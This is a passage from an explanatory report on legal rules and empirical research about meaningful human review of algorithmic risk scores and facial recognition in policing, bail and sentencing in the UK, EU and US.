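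The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* guidance describes this as an exemption for "certain, limited, reasons", while the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), a page for law enforcement agencies, describes it as a new safeguard. Both descriptions are fair, because the exemption comes with a requirement for later review. Avoiding prejudice to the investigation or prosecution of offences could cover most detective work, so how limited the reasons are will depend on how strictly courts read the condition that the exemption is "required". But the exemption lifts only the duties in section 50C, and the stricter rule for face matches and other sensitive data still applies.

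Section 50D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament. The minister could use this power to rule out a review that consists of clicking "agree", or to declare that such a review is enough. Regulations can also add to the four safeguards, fill in detail, or list measures that fall short, but they cannot weaken the safeguards. However, the minister can loosen the definition of meaningful human involvement, which determines whether the safeguards apply at all.

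The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Under the amended section 96, their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The sergeant in version A, who could press a button to release the man but had strong reasons not to, would easily satisfy this test, as would a reviewer who has never rejected anything. The test may also apply to some police officers, because the ICO explains that forces on joint national security operations can work under the intelligence services' data protection rules if the Home Secretary approves.

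### What the regulator expects

In mid-2026 the ICO's law enforcement page for police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still described the old statutory ban, under a notice that the guidance was being reviewed. According to the page, human intervention means carefully analysing the decision and all the available input and output data, "rather than just a token review", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

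The same page describes fully automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. That is true only if officers are meaningfully involved in the decisions. A force whose reviewers are nominal is making fully automated decisions and may not know it. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the regulator found many firms with automated recruitment tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that several did not realise or admit it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Neither finding is about the police, but any organisation that has staff sign off automated decisions could easily make the same mistake.

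The most detailed account of the test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the general data protection rules. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
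- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO wants human review in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or only typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

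Version A would probably fail, because the sergeant could not see what the score was based on. But the draft requires less than the checklist in the previous section. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness. The manager appears to look only at data the system already had. That may be enough for lateness, but in the custody case the fact that mattered was the brother's spare room, and a reviewer could meet all five of the ICO's criteria without asking about it.

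The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) does not, strictly, apply to police investigations, and it refers law enforcement bodies to their own guide. But the phrase is the same and comes from the same Act, so a force would be unwise to assume that it sets a lower standard for the police.

In August 2026 Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions in 2027. The regulations behind the code define automated decisions partly by reference to section 50C, so the code should apply to the police as well. Courts will have to take it into account. The code had apparently not appeared by November, since Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it.

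### Discretion that an official may not give away

English judges dealt with nominal decision-makers long before computers, usually in cases where one official had deferred to another. They developed two rules, which apply even when data protection law does not.

The rule against delegation means that when Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person has to make it. For example, under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a custody officer who holds someone after charge to stop them offending must personally believe, on reasonable grounds, that this is necessary, and must record the grounds in writing. One-click detention, as in version A, would be hard to defend under this Act even without data protection law.

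A person with a legal power to decide may take advice but must not let the adviser make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although he had signed the refusal himself, the court quashed it because the real decision was the agriculture minister's. A sergeant who always detains when a risk tool shows a red banner is doing much the same as the minister who signed the refusal.

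The rule against fettering discretion means that an official with a choice must keep an open mind about how to use it. Officials may have a policy and usually follow it, but they must be willing to listen to someone with an unusual case. Pinsent Masons give the example of an official who has several legal options but sets up a yes-or-no process that follows an algorithm's recommendations. A custody screen that offered only "detain" and "release" would leave out bail with conditions, which was the sergeant's answer in version B.

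Neither rule has yet produced a leading judgment on police software, so the best guide is *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers by Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court. He suggests that a tool could be lawful as an aid where the human decision-maker can show that they oversaw it meaningfully and not as a token gesture, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions are close to the European guidelines of 2018. Lord Sales adds that courts should look at whether the official considered how the tool performs in live use, how its inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how uncertain the link is between those inputs and the prediction, and how much weight to give to facts outside the algorithm. Few custody sergeants could work all of that out when making a decision, so the force would have to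 do most of it for them beforehand.

Sales also warns that courts resist reasons that officials produce only after someone challenges the decision. An officer who clicked "agree" may therefore struggle to rely on an explanation written after the challenge. But Sales also acknowledges that treating like cases alike is a virtue in public administration, and that software can be more consistent than a group of tired officials. The rule against fettering does not require an officer to depart from the tool occasionally for the sake of it.

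The courts have drawn a similar line for arrests. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that an arresting officer must personally suspect the person on reasonable grounds, and that an order from a superior is not enough by itself. The grounds can come from other people, though, and in *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001) the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer could supply them. So an officer who believes a facial recognition alert may well have reasonable suspicion, while one who arrests only to follow the system's instruction may not, even though the two arrests look the same to an onlooker.

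Having a human decide does not fix a tool that measures the wrong thing. Public officials must base their decisions on relevant considerations, and Yeung and Harkens argue that many risk scores fail this test because developers train them on arrest data, which include many people who committed no crime and omit many crimes. If the legal question is whether a man will offend on bail, the likelihood that the police will arrest him again is a different matter. Yeung and Harkens think it would be unlawful to hold someone solely on a forecast of rearrest. Even an officer with enough time and authority could mistake such a forecast for a prediction of offending if it were labelled "reoffending risk".

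These requirements are hard to enforce. In judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions, judges examine how an official reached a decision but not usually whether it was right. They seldom hear witnesses or order the other side to hand over documents, yet a claimant may need to see the software's code and pay an expert to explain it. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector, and Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports the commission's view that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising them. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

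### The human check in *Bridges*

Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition in Cardiff. When the software raised an alert, an operator compared the two faces and decided whether officers should approach. The High Court ruled for the police in 2019 and saw this human check as an important safeguard.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on three grounds, which Tomlinson (2020) summarises in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*. The force's use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", as the right to private life requires. Its data protection impact assessment was inadequate. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, among others.

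The Court of Appeal did not accept the human check as a substitute for investigating bias under the equality duty. The force had never established whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities, and it pointed to the operator who checked alerts before anyone acted on them. The duty concerns the process a public body follows, so the force had to take reasonable steps to find out about bias even if an operator later checked each alert. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly about identity, which is why English judges warn juries about eyewitnesses who say they recognise a defendant.

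A practical reason to think the judges were right is that an operator sees only one alert at a time. She might correctly reject two wrong matches of Black women in one day and still not know that the software produces such matches twice as often for Black women as for white men. She also doesn't see the wanted people the software missed. A force can find these patterns only by counting across many cases.

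The court understood why the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but held that this did not relieve the police force of its own duty to check for bias. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as answering whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm for discrimination. After *Bridges*, that burden is on the police. The court did not find that the software was biased. It also did not assess how well the operators rejected bad matches, and its ruling requires the police to test the software but not the operators.

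### The European Union

Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires EU countries to ban decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. These must include at least a right to human intervention. Britain had essentially the same rule until February 2026. The Directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, whether or not a human is involved.

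The EU's Court of Justice has twice looked past the person who formally made a decision to how it was reached. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German agency calculated credit scores and banks decided on the loans. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The case concerned the general data protection rules, and it is unclear how far the court would extend the ruling to policing. If it did, a risk score that officers nearly always follow could legally count as the decision, even if an officer signed it.

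The other case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerned the airline passenger data that police use to pick out travellers, as in Wagner's border example. The law already required staff to review each automated match individually. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these reviews, which took place before travellers reached the border guard, had found that at least five out of every six people flagged were wrong matches. The court required clear criteria for the reviews and held that the human's conclusion must prevail over the software's. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because reviewers might be unable to tell why the system had flagged someone.

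The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules about the tools themselves. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. Having a person involved is therefore not enough to make a banned use lawful.

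Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many police tools. Manufacturers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the police force that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It is unusual for a statute to mention automation bias, but a manufacturer could probably meet that requirement with a well-placed warning. Experiments are needed to show whether such warnings work.

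For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition in a crowd, Article 14(5) also forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Most of the benefit of the second check depends on its being separate from the first. Suppose each checker wrongly approves one in five false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in 25. But if the second checker can see that the first has approved and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in five.

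Policing is also where the rule is weakest. The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. There is a reasonable argument for exempting a single officer who is watching live alerts on a busy street, because a wanted person might get away during a second check. The argument is much less persuasive for a search of old CCTV footage, where the detective usually has time for a second check.

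For those later searches, Article 26(10) requires the police to obtain authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, when they are looking for a particular suspect or convicted person. It must come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. The police do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence, which will exempt many of the searches that produce candidate matches. But in every case, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. Article 5 contains the same rule for live facial recognition.

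The duties for high-risk systems in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 delay them until 2 December 2027 for police tools. Police in the EU must already respect the bans in Article 5 and the national laws that implement the 2016 Directive, but the two-person check is not yet in force.

### The United States

The best-known American case concerns a judge. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting itself. A report for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because the company kept its method secret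 and the scores described groups rather than him as an individual.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk too often.

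The demand for independent reasons resembles the best part of the checklist, because a judge who has to justify the sentence without the score must look for other grounds. But a judge can easily find such grounds after deciding. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, but no one could test this because he had seen the scores before he decided. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself had trouble understanding how the tool worked. If the state's highest judges could not get a clear account of it, a page of warnings was unlikely to help a trial judge much.

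*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts and concerns sentencing. Congress has passed no general law on how police use AI. The Fourth Amendment still requires probable cause for an arrest, and the judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed applied constitutional law. White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to provide human oversight, operator training and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI, which includes many law enforcement uses. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases, and the memorandum does not bind the state and local police who make most American arrests.

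Some states have filled part of the gap. A 2020 Washington law requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the British Parliament, Washington's legislature defined the term, requiring that the reviewer be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado adopted a similar law in 2022. Since October 2024, police in Maryland have needed independently obtained evidence in addition to a face match to establish probable cause.

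Virginia has the broadest rule for prosecutors, covering far more than facial recognition. Under a 2025 law, an AI tool's recommendation may not be the sole basis for decisions about pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing or parole, among others, and a human must make each decision. Yet a prosecutor who glanced at a file, saw one other fact and followed the software would seem to comply, because "sole basis" rules require other information in the file but don't require anyone to read it carefully.

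### Presence, power and proof

The table compares the rules by what they require of the human, and of whoever supervises the human.

| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must that person be able to change the result? | Must anyone check whether they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK police, sections 50A to 50D | Beforehand for face matches and other sensitive data, unless a law allows otherwise or the person consents. For other data, sometimes only on request or afterwards. | Yes, or the involvement is not meaningful. | No |
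| UK intelligence services, section 96 | A person must have an opportunity to, or extra rules apply. | Yes, but they need never use the power. | No |
| English rules on delegation and fettering | Yes, where the law gives a person the decision. | Yes, and they must be willing to. | Only a court, if somebody sues. |
| Equality duty after *Bridges* | A human check does not satisfy the duty. | Not relevant | The force must check the software for bias, but not the human. |
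| EU Directive, Article 11 | At least on request, where a law permits automated decisions. | The right to intervention implies it. | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Yes, and two people for some face matches. | Yes | Partly. Forces must monitor the system, and logs must show who verified a match. |
| *Loomis* | Yes, the judge. | Yes, and with independent reasons. | An appeal court, if the offender appeals. |
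| Washington State | Yes | Yes, by definition. | No duty to count reversals. |
| Virginia | Yes | Implied, since the tool may not be the sole basis. | No |

The last column of the table is the emptiest. Finding out which outputs were wrong takes time and money, and no statute in the table provides for either. The EU's logging requirement comes closest. If the logs show the same two people confirming 400 matches in a row, an inspector has a place to start investigating, but nobody is obliged to look for that pattern.

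The gap matters most in a case like version A. The prisoner could make three credible arguments in English law: that the sergeant's involvement was not meaningful, that the software had in effect made her decision, or that her recorded grounds were empty. But to make any of them he would have to know what was on her screen, which the log does not show.

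## How people respond to algorithmic advice: the experiments and field studies

The law rarely requires checks on how people use algorithmic advice, but researchers have done some. They have shown scores to online workers, judges, child welfare staff and police officers, and recorded whether each person followed the scores, ignored them or followed only some. Most people followed only some, which counts against the claim that humans in the loop simply defer to the machine. However, many people who departed from the advice would have done better to follow it.

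### Online workers who saw only what the algorithm saw

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read short profiles of 25 people who had been arrested and estimated how likely each was to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. The defendants were real and courts had released all of them, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a risk score from an algorithm about as accurate as the tools in American courts. The algorithm used five facts, such as age and number of previous arrests, all of which appeared in the profiles along with the defendant's race and sex. Workers could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy.

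Green and Chen marked each prediction by squaring its error and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect prediction earned 1. Workers who didn't see the algorithm's score averaged 0.756, hardly better than the 0.75 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Workers who saw the score averaged 0.786, and the algorithm alone would have earned 0.807. The rate of false positives, meaning high estimates for people who then did nothing wrong, was 17.7% without the score, 14.8% with it and 10.1% for the algorithm alone. The score helped, but most workers would have done even better by copying it. Of the 156 who described their method, the ten who said they always followed the algorithm did best and the nine who ignored it did worst.

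The workers gave the score more weight than their own judgement but did not fully adopt it. Green and Chen measured the score's influence by how far it moved predictions from the average estimate of workers who had not seen it towards the score itself. If those workers put a man's risk at 30%, the score was 50%, and the workers who saw the score averaged 42%, it had moved them 60% of the way. The actual average was 61%.

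The workers were poor at judging when to trust the algorithm. Those who felt more confident made worse predictions, and workers' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 cases. The test was harsh because nobody told them how any case turned out, though custody sergeants seldom find out either.

The score also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. When it was higher than the unaided estimate, it moved workers' predictions 68% of the way toward the score for Black defendants and 54% for white ones. When it was lower, its effect did not differ by race. Workers also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this second gap came from Black defendants' longer records of arrests and missed court dates, which the algorithm had already counted and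 the workers counted again. Even so, seeing the score improved predictions about both groups by a similar amount.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* compared ways of presenting a score. In the experiments, 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. One group saw no score, and a second saw only the score. A third found the answer already filled in to match the score, a fourth read an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it, and a fifth learned the true outcome after each case. The last group had to make their own prediction before seeing the score and could then revise it.

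Having people make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best. In the defendant task, it raised the average from 0.774, for people who were simply shown the score, to 0.782. The gain is small, but the scale is also narrow. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, so a worker who answered 30% every time would have averaged roughly 0.781. The algorithm averaged 0.803. What people learned from the score may partly have been how common violations are, which would help explain why those who predicted first did better than workers who never saw a score (0.772 against 0.750), even in the predictions they made before each score appeared.

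The effect on racial differences was larger. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, people who were simply shown it moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Among people who predicted first, the gap was seven percentage points instead of 38. Green and Chen measured influence in that group against each worker's own first guess, so the two figures are not quite comparable. But the gap also fell by about three quarters on a simpler measure, how far people ended up above or below the score for each race. This is decent support for hiding the score until the officer has made a provisional decision, as in version B of the custody case, though more for fairness than for accuracy.

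Other popular remedies did little to help. Explaining the score brought no significant improvement over showing it alone. Feedback made people's predictions worse, apparently because they saw that each defendant either offends or doesn't and began to answer 0% or 100%. Filling in the answer beforehand made no measurable difference to accuracy, but the participants earned a few cents for each good prediction and did not have to contact a senior officer to change the answer. In nine of the ten combinations of task and presentation, people did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

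These findings concern predictions, which are only part of a decision. A judge who thinks a man has a 30% chance of missing court must still weigh that risk against the man's job and liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions as well as predictions, and found that seeing a score changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk when making decisions, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. A tool could therefore make an officer's predictions more accurate but their decisions worse, by shifting policy in ways no legislature had chosen.

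### Virginia's judges and a score they used less over time

Judges have far more information than a five-line profile, and a professional duty to consider it. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving them risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, mainly so that low-risk offenders could avoid prison. The sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, an alternative to jail or prison, for offenders who scored below a cutoff, but judges could disregard the recommendation.

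Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly alike except for the recommendation, so differences in their sentences show its effect. Offenders who just qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

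Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing the change in sentences for offenders who received scores with the change for those who did not. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same but shifted from lower-risk to higher-risk people. They found no robust evidence that this shift reduced crime, although it should have if the scores gave judges new information. The version they published in 2024 likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety.

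Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. Sentences are also supposed to reflect blame, which the tool did not measure, so these overrides count as errors only if reoffending is all that matters.

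Differences in treatment by race are harder to defend in this way. Judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Racial disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

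Judges also came to use the scores less over the years. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges did not find them useful, and with reason, since even under ideal conditions a model the two researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Something similar happened in Kentucky, which required risk scores in all pretrial decisions from 2011. Green and Chen recount that the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges in both states followed the scores less over time, whereas people who worry about automation bias usually expect it to deepen as users get comfortable with a tool.

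### The randomised trial in Dane County

The trial with the strongest design took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either a signature bond, which lets people go home on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The researchers calculated the score for every hearing, and the judge saw it in about half.

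| Judge's decision | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, score hidden | 510 | 195 |
| Cash bail, score hidden | 89 | 149 |
| Signature bond, score shown | 543 | 162 |
| Cash bail, score shown | 70 | 173 |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases after seeing the score and in 69.9% without seeing it, so the score changed the decision, on balance, in about one case in 18. An inspector who had only the first figure might overestimate the tool's influence. (*Man and machine* gives 70% as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations, but in the trial's own figures that is the rate without them.) Even after seeing the score, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score, so the score slightly changed who had to pay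 but not how many.

As with the custody sergeant's decision to detain, nobody learns how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to compare the two groups' errors without this information. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The number given cash bail unnecessarily is N minus the number who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, and court records show that second number. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's count of unnecessary cash bail is subtracted from the other's.

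By this method, the judge made mistakes at the same rate with or without the score. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for the tool's error rate. Those limits were enough to show that the tool alone would have done significantly worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime. It was too harsh, recommending cash bail for many people who would not have offended. Part of the fault may lie in the formula that turns ratings into recommendations. Somebody had to choose how much risk justifies bail, and a more lenient formula would have produced fewer false alarms. In 2024 they tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it also did worse than the judge.

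This is almost the opposite of the laboratory result, in which the algorithm beat the people. It also comes from a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who gets a score in every second case may, to be consistent, settle into a way of working that doesn't depend on it, but might come to rely on the score if it were there every time. If so, the trial would understate the effect of adopting the tool fully. Raji and Liu support this with a mathematical model and simulations rather than another trial, so it remains a possibility. They also describe how to test it, by giving different decision-makers the score in different proportions of their cases and seeing whether the proportion matters.

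Other research on judges also finds modest effects, though much of it is weak. *Man and machine* cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. *Man and machine* argues that frequent overrides, together with the decline in Virginia, should ease fears of automation bias. That seems right for judges using this type of score, but overrides can also be mistaken. In a bail study that the review also covers, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges who did better appeared to draw on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The others gave weight to facts that predict little, and were significantly more likely to jail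 people with an out-of-state address.

### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a direct test of whether people notice when a score is wrong. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score calculated from public records. For a time, the fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown.

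The workers had changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when its score was wrong, and they overrode many erroneous scores even when this required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken with the caller and could look through the family's records, so a score that was far too low would not fit what they had just heard and read.

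This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a human to catch a machine's mistakes, and because the fault was accidental, the workers were not behaving as subjects in an experiment. However, a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, which was itself only an estimate of what might happen to the child. Workers may be better at spotting a miscalculated score than a family whom the tool misjudged while working properly. Some evidence suggests that they can do more than catch glitches. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studied the same county over four years and found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9%, when following the algorithm alone would have made it 20%.

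### Police officers

Few experiments have given police officers algorithmic advice. In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen presented 124 Dutch officers with up to three fictional incidents: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers chose between two places to intercept the fleeing offenders, and a mock system recommended one. Based on interviews with police, the researchers designed the options so that one place fitted officers' professional instincts and the other went against them. For example, a spot near the motorway fitted the cash machine robbery because those robbers usually flee that way by car.

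Officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, and the more they trusted it, the more likely they were to follow it. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that police are prone to confirmation bias (favouring whatever supports an existing belief) and not to automation bias. But the difference in trust was small, and officers still trusted unwelcome advice fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust at about 5.3 for advice that matched their view and about 4.9 for advice that didn't. The scenarios also had no correct answer. An officer who rejected advice that went against experience may have been right to do so, and the experiment cannot show whether officers catch mistakes.

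In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 police captains in Colombia, the rank that usually decides where patrols go. The captains saw the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate, the share of crimes that get reported, for two imaginary neighbourhoods. They earned money for choosing the one with more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate had 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate had 200. The captains were right in 77% of cases where the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but in only 41% of cases like this example, where they had to adjust for reporting rates, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

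Some captains then received advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment, and others from a simpler one that only compared the reports. González and colleagues told them which kind they had. In the cases that needed an adjustment, the adjusting algorithm was right 78% of the time and the simpler one 13%, but neither improved the captains' accuracy. In those cases, the captains who had been worst at adjusting overrode the adjusting algorithm 68% of the time and the simpler one 20%. The captains who were better at adjusting overrode the simpler one more often.

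This should trouble anyone who designs a human role, because the officers who most needed correcting used their override power to reject the correction. They mostly agreed with the bad algorithm because they would have made the same mistake without it, which an agreement rate cannot distinguish from deference. The task was artificial, and a real captain would know things about both neighbourhoods that no report contains. But the calculation, dividing one number by another, was much simpler than anything a commercial policing tool does.

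*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people judge a tool that predicts crime hotspots. The participants were 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people without police experience. Some saw only the tool's choice, and others also saw an explanation in words, pictures or both. Words and pictures together made the retired officers trust the tool more, but their decisions were no better, and no type of explanation helped either group to trust the tool only when it deserved trust. With 12 officers spread over four conditions, the police result is very weak evidence, although it agrees with Selten's and with Green and Chen's. Serving officers had been reluctant to take part because of the debate over the EU's AI Act, which may be one reason such studies are rare.

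None of these experiments involved prosecutors. The closest evidence is from Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac attribute the leniency towards young defendants to judges and prosecutors, without separating the two.

### Why people follow a score in one place and resist it in another

The largest difference between the studies is probably how much people knew beyond what the algorithm used. Green and Chen's workers had the algorithm's five facts plus race and sex, which helped little, so their departures from the score mostly added random error. The Dane County judge could read the police report and hear the lawyers, and the child welfare workers had spoken to the caller. It makes sense that people with little extra information do best by copying the tool, and that people with more can sometimes beat it. Angelova and colleagues' finding about the better judges and the software fault in Allegheny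 County both fit this explanation, but neither study assigned the information at random. An experiment could give some officers only the score and others the full file as well, and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

Researchers have better evidence that people pursue aims other than those the tool was built for. In Virginia, they could calculate what full compliance with the tool would have meant for young defendants and compare it with what judges did. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, by contrast, the score changed what lay people cared about. Perhaps a judge with settled views on youth and blame can keep them, while an online worker new to bail decisions cannot. Nobody has tested this on new recruits or junior prosecutors.

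Expertise alone seems to explain less than one might hope. The Colombian captains each had at least 12 years' experience, and many still took the reports at face value. Those who had last worked in surveillance operations were about 21 percentage points more likely than administrative officers to ask for the reporting rates when given the choice. Captains who believed that real crime reports are unreliable also adjusted better. Making the rates more prominent on the screen did not help the captains who had ignored them. Teaching officers how a particular kind of data goes wrong may therefore do more than years of service or a clearer display, though González and colleagues did not test training.

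Incentives differ too. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet these offenders' sentences became shorter on average after the courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, but they did not test this explanation. Reputation seems to matter even when people have much less at stake than a custody sergeant does. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people who worried about how a recent acquaintance would see their choices made worse use of an AI's advice in classifying images.

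Workload is the explanation that matters most for the police, but it has the least evidence because none of these studies varied how much time people had or how many cases they handled. A sergeant with nine other people in the cells may not go against a score as readily as the judges in Virginia and Dane County did.

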